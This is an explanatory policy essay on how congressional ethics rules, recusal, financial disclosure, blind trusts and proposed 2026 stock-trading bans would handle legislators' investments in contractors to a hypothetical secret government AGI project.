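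U.S. Senate Rule XXXVII forbids a senator from knowingly using his position to introduce or help pass legislation if a principal purpose is to further only his own financial interest, that of his immediate family, or that of a "limited class" to which he, his family or a business they control belongs. A senator who owned a small AI company would break this rule if he wrote a grant program mainly to enrich that company. He would probably not break it by voting to buy Nvidia chips for the military while owning Nvidia shares, because the purchase would have an obvious public purpose even if it raised the share price.

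### Stricter rules for staff

Both chambers are stricter with their employees than with their members. Clause 12 of House Rule XXIII, the *Code of Official Conduct*, covers staff who must file financial disclosure reports. They may not take a personal and substantial part in contacting an executive agency or court about a nonlegislative matter that affects a company in which they have a significant financial interest. An aide may take part only if she tells her employer about the interest and obtains a written waiver stating that her participation is necessary, and the ethics committee receives a copy. The Senate has a similar rule.

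A House aide with a large holding in Nvidia needs a waiver to call the Pentagon and ask why it has delayed a contract with the company. The member she works for may make the same call without one, even if he owns ten times as much Nvidia stock, although the ethics manual urges him to seek advice first. Congress added the restriction on House staff in 1989, and a member who wanted to stop such calls could propose extending it to members.

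House rules are stricter in some situations. A member who requests an earmark, which directs money to a particular recipient or place, such as $50 million to a named AI company, must certify in writing that neither she nor her spouse has a financial interest in it. But the definition of an earmark generally excludes money that an agency awards through competition, so the rule would not apply to many large contracts. The House also expects members who are negotiating for a job to recuse themselves over even the appearance of a conflict with the possible employer, a stricter standard than it applies to a company they already partly own.

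### The voters who lose their vote

The main argument against forced recusal is that it deprives voters of representation. A House district has roughly 760,000 people, and if their representative can't vote on a bill, nobody else in the House votes for them. The House Ethics Committee adds that voters may have elected a member because she shares their economic interests. Voters in a district with a large chip factory might want a representative who knows the industry and has invested in it.

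This argument is strong for ordinary legislation. About one in five members of Congress has AI investments, and a strict rule would keep them all out of votes on AI safety, copyright, data centers and export controls. It would also cause repeated disputes over whether holdings in companies such as Amazon count as AI investments.

The argument is weaker for the oversight of one secret program. A cleared committee would work in "a narrow area", as the ethics committee says many executive officials do. Its members would review one project's budget, security and suppliers, and might phone its managers about particular contracts. That is much closer to an executive official's work, and criminal law generally bars executive officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own investments.

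Voters would also lose less from a recusal in the cleared committee than from one on the House floor. Most districts would have no representative on the committee, and voters in the others could not give their representatives their views on a program they had never heard of. A recused member could still vote on the defense bill as a whole. Her party might also be able to give her committee seat to someone without the conflict, whereas nobody can replace her on the House floor.

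Recusal could weaken oversight. If only 15 legislators know about a project and four must leave whenever the committee discusses its main contractor, the agency has fewer people to convince. The four might include the only member who understands chips. The agency or the majority party could also try to exclude a persistent critic by arguing that one of her investments was a conflict of interest. A sensible recusal rule for such a committee would therefore provide replacements for members who stand aside and have someone other than the program's managers decide when members must do so.

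### The Supreme Court and forced recusal

Some legislatures already require recusal. Alabama's constitution requires state legislators to disclose a personal or private interest in a bill and forbids them to vote on it, according to the NCSL's *Conflict of Interest-Related Recusal Provisions*. Alaska makes legislators declare a conflict before they vote in committee.

The Supreme Court considered a rule of this kind in *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* in 2011. Michael Carrigan sat on the city council of Sparks, Nevada. In August 2006 the council voted on a hotel and casino project called the Lazy 8, whose developer employed Carrigan's friend and campaign manager as a consultant. Carrigan asked the city attorney for advice and was told he could vote if he disclosed the friendship. He disclosed it and voted for the project, which lost 3 to 2.

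Nevada's ethics commission censured Carrigan under a state law that bars officials from voting on or advocating measures when a private interest might compromise their judgment. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan*, a trial court upheld the censure, but the Nevada Supreme Court reversed it, ruling that the law restricted too much protected speech.

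The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Nevada Supreme Court's decision. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a legislator's vote "is not personal to the legislator but belongs to the people". A legislator votes on the public's behalf and so has no personal free-speech right to cast that vote. Scalia also relied on history, since American legislatures have had recusal rules from the beginning. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, the Court also held that the First Amendment does not protect a legislator's arguments during debate on a bill.

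Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought votes do express something, citing Sam Houston, the Texas senator who outraged the South in 1854 by voting against a bill that let settlers decide whether to allow slavery. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined Scalia's opinion but warned that a recusal law could still be invalid if it was too vague or interfered with the relationship between politicians and their supporters. This concern applies especially to Carrigan's case, because almost every politician has friends who worked on the campaign. A rule that bars legislators from voting on contracts for companies whose shares they own would be much clearer and interfere less with political activity.

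*Carrigan* makes it unlikely that a clear recusal rule for Congress would violate the First Amendment. But the case concerned a state law and a city council, and it did not decide whether the House can take away a member's vote. Speakers have long doubted that it can. Scalia's reasoning that a legislator's vote belongs to the people can support either side. It implies that a member has no right to use the vote for her own profit, but the people might also object to losing it.

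### How many members would have to stand aside?

A recusal rule might remove an occasional member from a committee's votes, or it might remove so many that the committee couldn't work properly. The one-in-five figure gives a rough idea of which is more likely. Suppose that each member of a group has a 20 percent chance of having AI investments, and that one member's investments tell us nothing about another's. The chance that nobody in a group of eight has a conflict is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times, so the chance of at least one conflict is:

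1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent

If each member of a 15-member committee independently had a 20% chance of a conflict, the committee would have three conflicted members on average. It would have five or more about one time in six.

These recusals could change who controls the committee. Suppose it has eight members from the majority party and seven from the minority, and they split along party lines on whether to pause the project. If three members of the majority stand aside, the minority wins 7 to 5. If two from the majority and one from the minority stand aside, the vote ties 6 to 6, and a tied motion normally fails.

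The majority would keep its lead only if it had no more recusals than the minority. If each member again had a 20 percent chance of recusal, the majority would lose its lead about 42 percent of the time, with a 22 percent chance of a tie and a 20 percent chance that the minority would have more votes. A party that expected a close vote would then have a good reason to search its opponents' financial reports for conflicts.

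The calculation is only a starting point, because members' investments are probably not independent. Wealthy members are more likely to own AI stocks, and many of them use advisers who recommend the same popular companies. Members also seek seats on particular committees, and party leaders choose whom to appoint, so a committee isn't a random sample of Congress.

If conflicts cluster, some committees will have none and others will have far more than three. The chances also depend heavily on the share of members who have investments:

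| Chance that each member is invested | Chance of at least one conflict among eight | Expected conflicts among 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 57 percent | 1.5 |
| 20 percent | 83 percent | 3 |
| 40 percent | 98 percent | 6 |

The 10 percent row may be the most accurate if only shares in the project's actual contractors count. The 40 percent row could apply if the group were made up of unusually wealthy senior members. But even at 10 percent, a group of eight would more likely than not include a member with a conflict.

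### Screening members before they join

Congress could avoid most of these problems by checking members' investments before giving them a seat on the cleared committee. Anyone with shares in a likely contractor would have to sell them or let someone else serve. In Sludge's count, about 430 of the 535 members reported no AI investments, and a 15-member committee would need only eight from one party and seven from the other.

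Screening would keep the party balance stable, because members would not drop out before particular votes. It would also protect secrets better than recusal, because anyone who sees a senator with well-known Nvidia holdings leave a closed meeting can guess that the committee is about to discuss chips.

An older edition of the U.S. *Rules of the House of Representatives* records a precedent in which a member once submitted his resignation from a committee because of a disqualifying personal interest. Under the current House code, members charged with serious felonies should resign from their committees until the case ends. The Senate generally bars senators from serving on corporate boards. It makes an exception for some long-standing positions, but not for a senator whose committee has jurisdiction over an agency that regulates the company.

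Before members can receive classified information, the House also makes them swear not to disclose it. It could require a statement of their investments then, and ask an official with clearance to compare the statement with the project's list of suppliers.

Screening would deprive the committee of expertise, because some members who know the industry well would rather keep their shares than serve. A single check would also go out of date if a member bought shares after joining or the project changed suppliers, so the committee would have to repeat the check and forbid new purchases.

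The Gang of Eight would be the hardest to screen. The Speaker and the other party leaders learn certain secrets because of the positions they already hold, and neither party is likely to choose its leader based on investments. Congress could require the leaders to sell conflicting shares before a briefing, but an unexplained sale might reveal which companies were involved. Requiring them to sell when they become leaders would be safer, because there would not yet be a particular secret for the sale to reveal.

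## Can disclosure work when the program and its contractors are secret?

Congress relies mostly on voters to police its members' conflicts of interest. The House Ethics Committee says public disclosure gives constituents the information they need to judge a member's conduct in light of what she owns. The 1977 commission that recommended this approach also expected disclosure to deter conflicts, because members would know that voters could check for them.

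For disclosure to work, voters must be able to find out what the member owns, which companies a program pays, and what she did that affected those companies. They must also be able to vote her out while it still matters. All of this is possible with an ordinary bill. If a representative with $250,000 of Nvidia stock votes to buy Nvidia chips for the military, a local reporter can find her filing, the bill and her vote in an afternoon.

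If a state AGI project were classified, a reporter looking into a senator's investments would find only her disclosure filing. He wouldn't know that the project existed, that Nvidia supplied it, or that she had argued in a closed session for doubling the order. He would see that a member of a defense committee owned a very popular stock. Even if the story came out, a senator may not face voters for six years, and the project could be over by then.

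Disclosure would still do some good. Even without knowing about any particular program, voters can object to an Intelligence Committee member who owns $1 million of chip stocks, and the prospect of such objections may discourage the largest and most obvious holdings. But voters can't tell a member who owns shares in the secret supplier from a colleague who owns shares in another chipmaker.

### The surveillance court's Verizon shares

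Something similar happened with judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government surveillance requests in secret. In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked the court's order requiring Verizon to hand over customers' phone records in bulk. The judges had already been filing annual financial disclosures, and Gawker's *Judges Who OK'd NSA Spying Own Lots of Stock in Telecom Companies* examined them for telecom investments after the leak gave reporters a reason to look.

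VICE's *The Judges Approving NSA Surveillance Requests Keep Buying Verizon Stock* reported in 2014 that Judge James Zagel bought Verizon shares on May 28, 2013, about a week before the leak, and approved a renewal of the program in June 2014. It also reported that Judge Susan Wright bought up to $15,000 of the stock in October 2013.

These purchases may well have been harmless. Verizon wasn't a party to the court's proceedings, and an expert on judicial ethics told VICE that there was probably no conflict of interest, although he thought avoiding such shares would be more prudent. But before the leak, nobody outside the program could have used the filings to ask whether the judges had a conflict.

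The disclosure law, in the U.S. Code's *Failure to file or filing false reports*, requires Congress to keep a member's reports until six years after she leaves office and then destroy them, unless they are needed for an investigation. Classified records generally aren't automatically declassified for 25 years. By the time historians learned who had supplied a secret AI project, the official copies of its overseers' reports might be gone, though journalists and data companies would probably have kept their own. Congress could fix this cheaply by keeping the reports of cleared members until the program's records are open.

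### What the Pentagon's contractor lists leave out

A voter who suspected a secret program existed could check the Pentagon's lists of its contractors. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office, which coordinates the department's ethics programs, publishes lists of the ten largest contractors, the hundred largest, and all those with contracts above $25,000. *DOD Vendors with Contracts over $25,000.00* (2025) includes the chipmaker AMD, along with 3M and Adam's Falconry Service. It gives only names, so a reader can't tell what AMD sold or which program bought it.

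The list comes from the government's main contract database. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, exempts contracts from this database if the required data would be classified or if reporting them would compromise national security. A company whose only Pentagon contracts were secret should therefore be missing from the list.

The list has other gaps. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Advisory 15-01* (2015) warns that the list excludes companies that receive grants, are still seeking business, or have only smaller contracts. A chipmaker that supplied the project through a cloud company could also be missing, because the cloud company would hold the contract.

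Even unclassified contracts take time to become public. Under its contracting guidance, the DFARS PGI, the Pentagon withholds contract reports for 90 days after signing to reduce the risk to military operations. Members must report a trade within 45 days. If a member buys a company's shares on the day the company signs a contract, the public may learn of the purchase six weeks before it can learn of the contract.

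An audit of Pentagon officials suggests how much knowing what officials work on helps identify conflicts of interest. For the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Reviews by Ethics Officials for Conflicts of Interest* (2025), auditors compared 57,461 transactions that 950 senior officials had reported over 19 months with the hundred largest contractors. They found 349 officials with an interest in at least one of those companies. The department's ethics officials, who could ask what each person worked on, had identified potential conflicts for only 12. Most of the others had no duties involving the company or owned less than $15,000 of its stock.

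An outsider with the same filings and list would have had 349 names and no good way to pick out the 12. The auditors accepted the ethics officials' judgments rather than making their own, so the true number may be higher. They also left out the NSA, which uses different systems, and searched only for companies on a public list. The audit is weak evidence about secret contracts, even though its findings on ordinary ones are encouraging.

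### How a sale can give away a secret

Disclosure can also reveal too much. If a member of a cleared committee has to sell her shares in a supplier, the sale will appear in a public report, giving outsiders a clue that the company works on the secret program. Some current bills would make members announce sales in advance, which would give outsiders that clue even earlier.

Suppose an analyst at a foreign intelligence service thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain chip designer supplies a secret US project. Then a cleared member who rarely trades reports selling the company's shares. Assume that she would have had a 90 percent chance of selling that month if the company were a supplier, because the rules would require it, and a 5 percent chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should raise his estimate to:

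(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent

The numbers are invented, but varying them shows which sales would be most revealing:

| What the analyst sees | Chance of this if the company is a supplier | Chance if it is not | His new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member who rarely trades sells | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| One member who trades constantly sells | 90% | 40% | 20% |
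| Two members who rarely trade both sell | 81% | 0.25% | 97% |
| Every cleared member sells all AI stocks, as a public rule requires | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The analyst would learn little from one more sale by Ro Khanna's household, which makes thousands of trades. He would learn a great deal if two cautious investors made matching sales, unless a market crash or other news had given both a reason to sell.

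The risk also depends on how surprising the supplier is. Most analysts would already guess that a US project used Nvidia chips. They might learn much more from the sale of shares in a small company whose technology nobody had thought useful for AGI, and a rival government might even infer the project's technical approach from it.

A recusal creates no trading report, so fewer people would notice it. But a public notice explaining the member's absence could reveal as much as a sale would.

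### Confidential filing

Congress has no public system for checking its members' investments against secret contracts, so the remedies below and their drawbacks are inferred from rules elsewhere.

Members of a cleared committee could file a second, confidential report with an ethics officer who knows the program's contractors. The executive branch already has less senior staff file confidential reports under the Code of Federal Regulations so that their agencies can look for conflicts, while its senior officials disclose their finances publicly. The U.S. Code bars public release of the confidential reports, but it doesn't let anyone file one in place of a required public report.

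A cleared member could likewise keep filing her public report and add a confidential supplement. The supplement could give exact values where the public report gives broad ranges, and describe the terms of any private stake in an AI lab. The officer could then check her holdings against the program's contractors, which voters can't do because the contractors are secret.

It would be riskier to let members file only in secret. The law lets the president withhold the report of a person who works in intelligence if publishing it would reveal their identity or other sensitive information and compromise the national interest. Such a person may also get permission to file extra reports that protect their identity, despite the usual ban on false reports. The exception doesn't mention members of Congress, whose identities are already public.

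Agencies can also claim more secrecy than they need. In July 2014 the NSA refused to release the financial reports of Keith Alexander, its recently retired director. It cited a 1959 law that protects information about the agency, and it suggested that President Obama had approved the secrecy. Techdirt's *NSA Finally Releases Keith Alexander's Financial Disclosure Documents; National Security Remains Uncompromised* (2014) reports that Obama had not approved it, and that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had complied with similar requests.

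The NSA handed over 59 pages that October, after a journalist sued. VICE News reported that Alexander's investments included up to $50,000 in Synchronoss, a cloud storage company, and up to $15,000 in a semiconductor company. His supervisors had reviewed his holdings and found no conflict. They may have been right, and Synchronoss said it had never worked with the NSA, but without the lawsuit the public could not have judged for itself.

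Confidential filing for legislators would have the same weakness, because voters would have to trust the officer to check for conflicts that they used to check for themselves. The officer could publish a yearly statement that every cleared member had complied, without naming companies. Even a little more detail could be risky. If the statement said that one member had sold a conflicting investment, readers could search the public trading reports to see who had sold what.

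### A classified list of suppliers

The officer would need a list of the project's suppliers, which the project's own contracting staff would have to write. The list should include subcontractors, companies bidding for work, and the suppliers' main competitors, since an overseer who owns a competitor's shares may want the project to fail.

Because members' holdings are already public, the agency could check them against its list of contractors without showing the list to anyone in Congress. This would protect the secret well, but a program manager could report a critic's conflict and ignore the same conflict in an ally. An officer who worked for Congress would be fairer, though one or two more people would see the list.

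Acting on a match between a member's holdings and the secret list of contractors would be harder than finding one. A member ordered to sell a particular stock learns that the company is on the list, if she doesn't know already. If the shares belong to her husband, he and their broker have to find out too, although he has no clearance. The sale then appears in her public report. When the project adds a supplier in its third year, the officer has to order new sales just when outsiders would most like to know who won the contract.

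The officer could hide the real supplier by telling the member to sell ten stocks when only one was on the list. Someone who saw several members' orders could still look for the company they had in common. To prevent this, every order would have to list the same ten companies, which is close to banning a whole sector.

### Banning the whole sector

If every member of the cleared committee had to sell all AI, chip and cloud stocks on joining, their sales would give no clue about which companies supplied the project. Other institutions already have sector bans. The Pentagon has a related rule based on a public list. Senate-confirmed officials there must sell their holdings in any company that has been among the Pentagon's ten largest contractors in the previous five years.

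A sector ban would force many members to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the project. Congress would also have to decide whether the sector included the companies that build data centers and the electric utilities that power them. If it left out utilities and the project later signed a secret deal with one, adding utilities to the ban would raise the same suspicions as an individual sale.

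The ban could also reveal who had joined the committee and when. If 15 legislators sold their AI shares in the same month, reporters would want to know why, and they might discover a committee whose existence was secret. Congress could avoid this by applying the ban to everyone on the armed services and intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees, whether or not they knew about the project. That would affect many more members, but joining one of these committees is public and routine, so the sales would reveal very little.

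### Trading blackouts

A blackout is a period when insiders may not trade. Companies often impose one on their executives before announcing quarterly results and lift it soon afterward, when investors have the same information. Congress could impose one on cleared members around each classified briefing.

Deciding when the trading blackout should end would be difficult because a secret contract, unlike a company's results, has no known publication date and may stay secret for decades. Richard Burr sold his shares 20 days after his committee's closed briefing on COVID-19, so a two-week blackout would have expired by then. For an AGI project with regular briefings, a blackout long enough to be useful would probably last as long as the member served.

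A blackout can also make the influence problem worse. A member who owned a supplier's shares when the briefings began would have to keep them, and would continue to profit from decisions that helped the company. Blackouts therefore work best after members have sold their conflicting investments, when a blackout mainly prevents new purchases.

The timing of trades could also be revealing. If a household that usually trades every week stops for a month, an observer may guess that something important is under discussion. Fixed trading windows, such as the first week of each quarter, would avoid this if they applied to everyone and never moved because of a briefing. But a member could still trade on a secret in the next open window, so she would also have to commit to each trade months ahead.

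### Who could enforce the rules

Legislators get access to secrets without any check of their finances. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023). Their access comes with their office and depends largely on their committee assignments. The U.S. House publishes the names of members who have sworn its secrecy oath, but the oath doesn't mention investments.

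Congressional staff and executive branch employees face stricter rules than legislators do. Staff generally need a clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*. The U.S. Code requires executive branch employees who need classified information to give investigators consent to see their financial records, consumer reports and travel records. A senator who decides a secret project's budget doesn't have to give that consent, even though a junior Pentagon analyst working on the project does.

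The ethics committees would be the obvious enforcers, and the House committee already has some experience with secrets. It must investigate members who leak intelligence, it normally meets in private, and its members and staff take a separate oath of confidentiality. But none of this entitles them to learn about a particular secret program, and they can't judge whether a member owns shares in a supplier if they don't know who the suppliers are.

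The ethics committee might never hear of a problem. It can open a case itself, act on a sworn complaint that a member has filed or endorsed, or take a referral from the independent Office of Congressional Ethics. When a project is secret, almost the only legislators who could complain about a member are her colleagues on the cleared committee, who might depend on her vote or own the same shares.

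House rules are also based on the assumption that the facts of a case will eventually come out. The committee must generally publish the independent office's report within about 45 days, or about 90 if it takes an extension. If it sets up an investigative subcommittee, it can hold the report back for longer, but must name the member and describe the alleged violation. If the allegation were that a member bought shares in a supplier to a secret AGI project, the government would not let the committee publish that description.

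Congress could solve part of this by clearing a small group within each ethics committee, with equal numbers from both parties and a lawyer to assist them. When a member of the House ethics committee can't take part in a case, the Speaker names a substitute from the same party. The group could use the same method to replace a member who owned shares in a supplier.

The cleared group would also need authority to act alone. Under current House rules, referring a case to prosecutors requires approval from the full House or two-thirds of the ethics committee. Most of those voting would have no access to the evidence and would reasonably hesitate to accuse a colleague on the word of a few people.

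Removing a member from the cleared committee would be the easiest penalty to apply in secret. Party leaders largely control committee assignments and can reassign a seat without a trial or a published finding. But outsiders couldn't tell a real conflict from an excuse to remove a troublesome member. The penalty would be hardest to use against a party leader in the Gang of Eight, whose access comes with the leadership post.

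## What would the proposed stock-trading bans change?

If Congress banned its members from owning individual shares, nobody would have to check those shares against a secret list of suppliers. Several current bills would ban ownership, but the bill that got furthest in 2026 would stop members from buying shares while letting them keep what they already own. That would remove some chances to trade on inside information, but a member who oversees AI programs and arrived in Congress with $250,000 of Nvidia stock could still vote for measures that would raise its value.

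### The bills and their progress

The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2025) counted at least 21 proposals in the current Congress by November 2025. Three have received the most attention.

The Stop Insider Trading Act, in the U.S. House's *H.R. 7008* (2026), would ban members of Congress from buying stocks. Its author is Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chairs the House Administration Committee. The bipartisan Restore Trust in Congress Act would also ban them from owning stocks. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, sponsored the version in the U.S. Senate's *Restore Trust in Congress Act* (2026). The HONEST Act, sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, would also require members to sell their stocks but give them much more time to do so.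 It would cover the president and vice president as well. A Senate committee approved it in July 2025.

The House passed Steil's bill 232 to 198 on July 22, 2026. Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) describes the vote as mostly along party lines. Republicans had added a requirement that voters show photo identification, which Democrats called a poison pill. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who supports both measures, told the House that stock trading deserved a separate vote, according to the Congressional Record for that day. On September 30, the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

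House Republicans planned another vote after losing the midterm elections, but their leaders pulled the bill on December 1. Some Republicans had agreed with Democrats that it was too weak. On December 4, Steil released a wider version that would also cover the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). Like the earlier bill, it would bar purchases and require notice of sales. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, has a separate measure, and House votes were expected in the week of December 7.

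Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has promised that the House will then pass a "comprehensive stock trading ban". He probably has in mind something like the Democrats' Restore Trust in Government Act, which closely follows the Restore Trust in Congress Act but also covers the president and vice president. Any such bill would still have to pass the Senate, and either President Trump would have to sign a limit on his own investments or Congress would have to override his veto.

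### Buying, selling and owning

Steil's bill would bar members from buying shares in publicly traded companies, starting 180 days after it became law. To sell shares, a member would have to publish a notice 7 to 14 days beforehand, giving the planned date and the number of shares. Members could keep their existing shares indefinitely and automatically reinvest the dividends in the same stock.

Under the Restore Trust in Congress Act, sitting members would have 180 days to sell and new members would have 90. A member who inherited shares or acquired them by marriage would also have 90 days. The ethics committees could extend a deadline if a contract, for instance, prevented the member from selling.

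The U.S. Senate's *Halting Ownership and Non-Ethical Stock Transactions Act (HONEST) Act* would stop members from buying on the day it became law. After 90 days they could sell only to comply with the Act. But sitting members would not have to finish selling until their next term began, which makes a very large difference in the Senate. Suppose each bill became law on March 1, 2027:

| Bill | Deadline for a sitting House member to sell | Deadline for a senator whose term began in January 2027 |
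|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act | None | None |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | August 28, 2027 | August 28, 2027 |
| HONEST Act | January 2029, if reelected | January 2033, if reelected |

Under the HONEST Act, a senator on a cleared committee could keep shares in a program contractor for almost six years, and a state AGI project might begin and end in that time. A senator who retired at the end of the term, or a president already serving a second term, would never have to sell while in office because no new term would follow. Officials who took office after the law passed would have to sell before they were sworn in.

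The slow timetable may make the bill easier to pass because it lets current members decide whether to run again under the new rules. Roy made a similar calculation about Steil's bill. He told the House that he preferred to make members sell, "but you have to build a coalition".

### Whose investments would the bans cover?

All three bills cover spouses and dependent children. They leave out adult children, parents, siblings and unmarried partners, so a member could comply with a forced sale by selling her shares to her adult son at the market price. The Congressional Research Service lists one proposal that would cover siblings, parents and adult children, and another that would cover congressional staff. None of the three main bills covers staff, even those who work for a cleared committee.

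The HONEST Act gives conflicting start dates for its rules on spouses. One clause bars a spouse from acquiring investments as soon as the bill becomes law, but another starts the ban on a spouse's purchases with the member's next term. Unless Congress fixes this, members could argue for up to six years that their spouses were still free to buy.

Democrats objected that Steil's July bill left out the president. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, told the House that Trump had made more trades since his inauguration than all 535 members of Congress combined. In a government AGI project, the president would probably have more influence than any legislator over which company won. Covering him would address a bigger conflict of interest but also give him a personal reason to veto the bill.

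### Private companies and small businesses

Steil's July bill applies only to companies whose shares are registered for public trading. A member could still buy shares in OpenAI, if she could find a seller, or in an AI startup bidding for a secret contract. The bill would also have allowed Lisa McClain's household to buy its private xAI shares. Morelle raised that case without naming the household, and estimated that the shares might have earned $150,000 after SpaceX took over xAI and went public.

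The Restore Trust in Congress Act covers private shares, but it exempts any "small business concern", a term defined in the law on federal help for small firms. The government sets the size limits for each industry, usually by revenue or number of employees. An AI startup with 40 employees and almost no sales might therefore count as small even if investors valued it at $1 billion. The exemption makes sense for a family restaurant or farm, but it could also cover shares in a startup whose value depended almost entirely on one government contract.

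The HONEST Act handles this better because it exempts a small business only if the ethics committee decides that it presents no conflict of interest. For example, the committee could let a senator keep his hardware store but make him sell his share of a drone company. The committee would have trouble judging a secret supplier, because it might not know that the company had a contract.

The HONEST Act would also make members report federal contracts, loans and grants that went to their households or to businesses they own and control. This would cover a contract won by a company that a member's husband ran, but probably not one won by a company in which he owned 10 percent.

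Private investments can be hard to sell by a deadline. The HONEST Act gives members extra time to sell investments in private funds, but not shares held directly in a startup. The Restore Trust in Congress Act allows more time for both. It requires members to sell at fair market value, but a startup has no daily share price, and a buyer who wanted a favor from the member could overpay. An ethics committee should find out who is buying and perhaps order an independent valuation.

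### How blind trusts work

To set up a qualified blind trust, a member transfers her investments to an independent trustee, with the approval of her ethics committee. If the trustee then buys shares in an AI company, he is not allowed to tell her, so she has no reason to favor the company. An account that her broker manages for her does not qualify, even if she never gives him instructions.

A legislator's blind trust isn't blind at first, because she knows what she put into it. If she transfers $250,000 of Nvidia stock, she knows that she still benefits when Nvidia's shares rise. The disclosure law requires the trustee to tell her when the trust has sold all of an original holding or the holding's value has fallen below $1,000. Until she gets that notice, she can assume that she still owns some Nvidia stock. If the trustee keeps the stock, the trust could remain partly transparent for her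 whole career.

A blind trust does more to prevent trading on inside information. A legislator can't tell her trustee to sell after a classified briefing, and the trustee doesn't know what she heard. The trustee's individual sales also aren't reported publicly, so a foreign analyst would have fewer clues about which companies supply a secret project.

Proposals in Congress treat blind trusts differently. The TRUST in Congress Act, an older proposal that its supporters have reintroduced, would require members to put their shares in a blind trust and keep the trust until at least 180 days after leaving office. The Restore Trust in Congress Act would also require the trustee to sell the individual shares, and the HONEST Act would eventually abolish members' blind trusts. Once a trust can hold only index funds and government bonds, a member gains little from paying a trustee to keep the holdings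 secret from her.

Steil's July bill has a much looser exemption for trusts. It exempts any trust if the member and her family have no authority over the trustee and the trustee isn't a close relative. The trustee may tell them what the trust holds, so a member could get a list of the AI shares her trust bought each week and then vote on a bill that affected those companies. The other two bills also exempt some family trusts, but only if a relative set up the trust and no one in the member's household contributed to it.

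### Penalties

The penalties in all three bills are much larger than the $200 fee for a late trading report. Suppose a member's Nvidia shares were worth $150,000 when she joined Congress. Under Steil's bill, if she sold them for $250,000 without giving notice, she would owe 10 percent of the sale plus her gain since taking office:

(0.10 × $250,000) + ($250,000 − $150,000) = $125,000

If she bought shares illegally, she would also have to sell them. The minimum fee is $2,000, and she couldn't use campaign money or her office budget to pay it.

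Under the Restore Trust in Congress Act, a member who illegally kept $250,000 of stock would owe 10 percent of its value, or $25,000, plus the profit from any illegal transaction. The bill doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent fee repeats if she still refuses to sell. If she paid it only once, she might reasonably keep shares she expected to double.

The HONEST Act would close this gap by penalizing her again at least every 30 days. Each penalty would be a month's salary or 10 percent of the investment, whichever is greater. If she held $250,000 of Nvidia stock, each penalty would be $25,000, and ten penalties would equal the value of the shares if the price didn't change. For a $100,000 stake in a startup, each penalty would be her monthly salary of $14,500.

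All three bills leave enforcement to the ethics committees, which have often waived even the current $200 fee. Steil's bill lets the committees consider mitigating circumstances. The Restore Trust in Congress Act requires them to publish every fine, the reason for it and the result. Publication would help journalists notice if a committee treated members of one party more leniently, though it wouldn't reveal cases the committee had ignored.

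### One household under each bill

A hypothetical House member's household owned three investments before she was elected: $250,000 of Nvidia shares, $100,000 of shares in a private AI startup, and $500,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and whose shares trade on a stock exchange (an exchange-traded fund).

| Rules | $250,000 of Nvidia | $100,000 in a private AI startup | $500,000 in an S&P 500 fund |
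|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Keep, buy or sell, but report trades | Keep, buy or sell, but report trades | Keep, buy or sell |
| Stop Insider Trading Act, July version | Keep; no new purchases; publish notice before selling | Keep, buy or sell, under current reporting rules | Keep, buy or sell |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Sell within 180 days | Sell within 180 days, unless it counts as a small business or gets an extension | Keep, buy or sell |
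| HONEST Act | No new purchases; sell by next term | No new purchases; sell by next term, unless the ethics committee clears it as a small business | Keep, buy or sell |

Steil's December version would treat her Nvidia shares much as his July version does. She couldn't buy more and would have to give at least seven days' notice before selling. Adding the president and the Supreme Court to the bill doesn't affect what this household owns.

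Suppose a legislator who owns Nvidia shares learns in a classified committee briefing that the government is about to place a very large order with the company. Today she could buy another $250,000 of shares, though doing so would probably be a crime. If the price then rose 14 percent, she would make about $35,000 on the new shares. Steil's bill would bar the purchase, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what she had heard in the briefing. That would improve on a law under which no member has ever been prosecuted.

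But the shares she already owns would also rise by 14 percent, gaining her another $35,000 without a trade. If she had pushed the agency to place the order, she would have profited from her own influence. Morelle made this argument with the example of a member of the Armed Services Committee who owns Boeing stock, praises the company's equipment to Pentagon officials, and sells after the price goes up. Steil's bill would not prevent either case.

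The bill could even lead her to keep her Nvidia stock for longer, because if she sold it, she couldn't buy it back until she left Congress. While she held it, she would have a stake in every chip decision her committee made.

Trading on bad news is harder to prevent than trading on good news. A legislator who learned in a briefing that a project was about to drop Nvidia as a supplier could publish a notice, wait a week and sell her shares. The delay would matter if the secret came out quickly. Richard Burr sold his shares a week before the market crashed in February 2020, so a seven-day wait would have removed much of the benefit, and reporters would have seen from his notice that the chairman of the Intelligence Committee was about to sell. But a classified change of supplier might stay secret for months, and a week's delay would then make little difference.

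She could also publish notices routinely, since the bill doesn't limit how many she can file. Each notice allows a sale between 7 and 14 days later, and she must withdraw it if she decides not to sell. If she filed one every week, she would almost always have permission to sell, and the public would learn very little from her notices. This matters because some of the best evidence of well-informed trading in Congress concerns sales and bets that a stock will fall, which a ban on buying shares would leave largely unrestricted.

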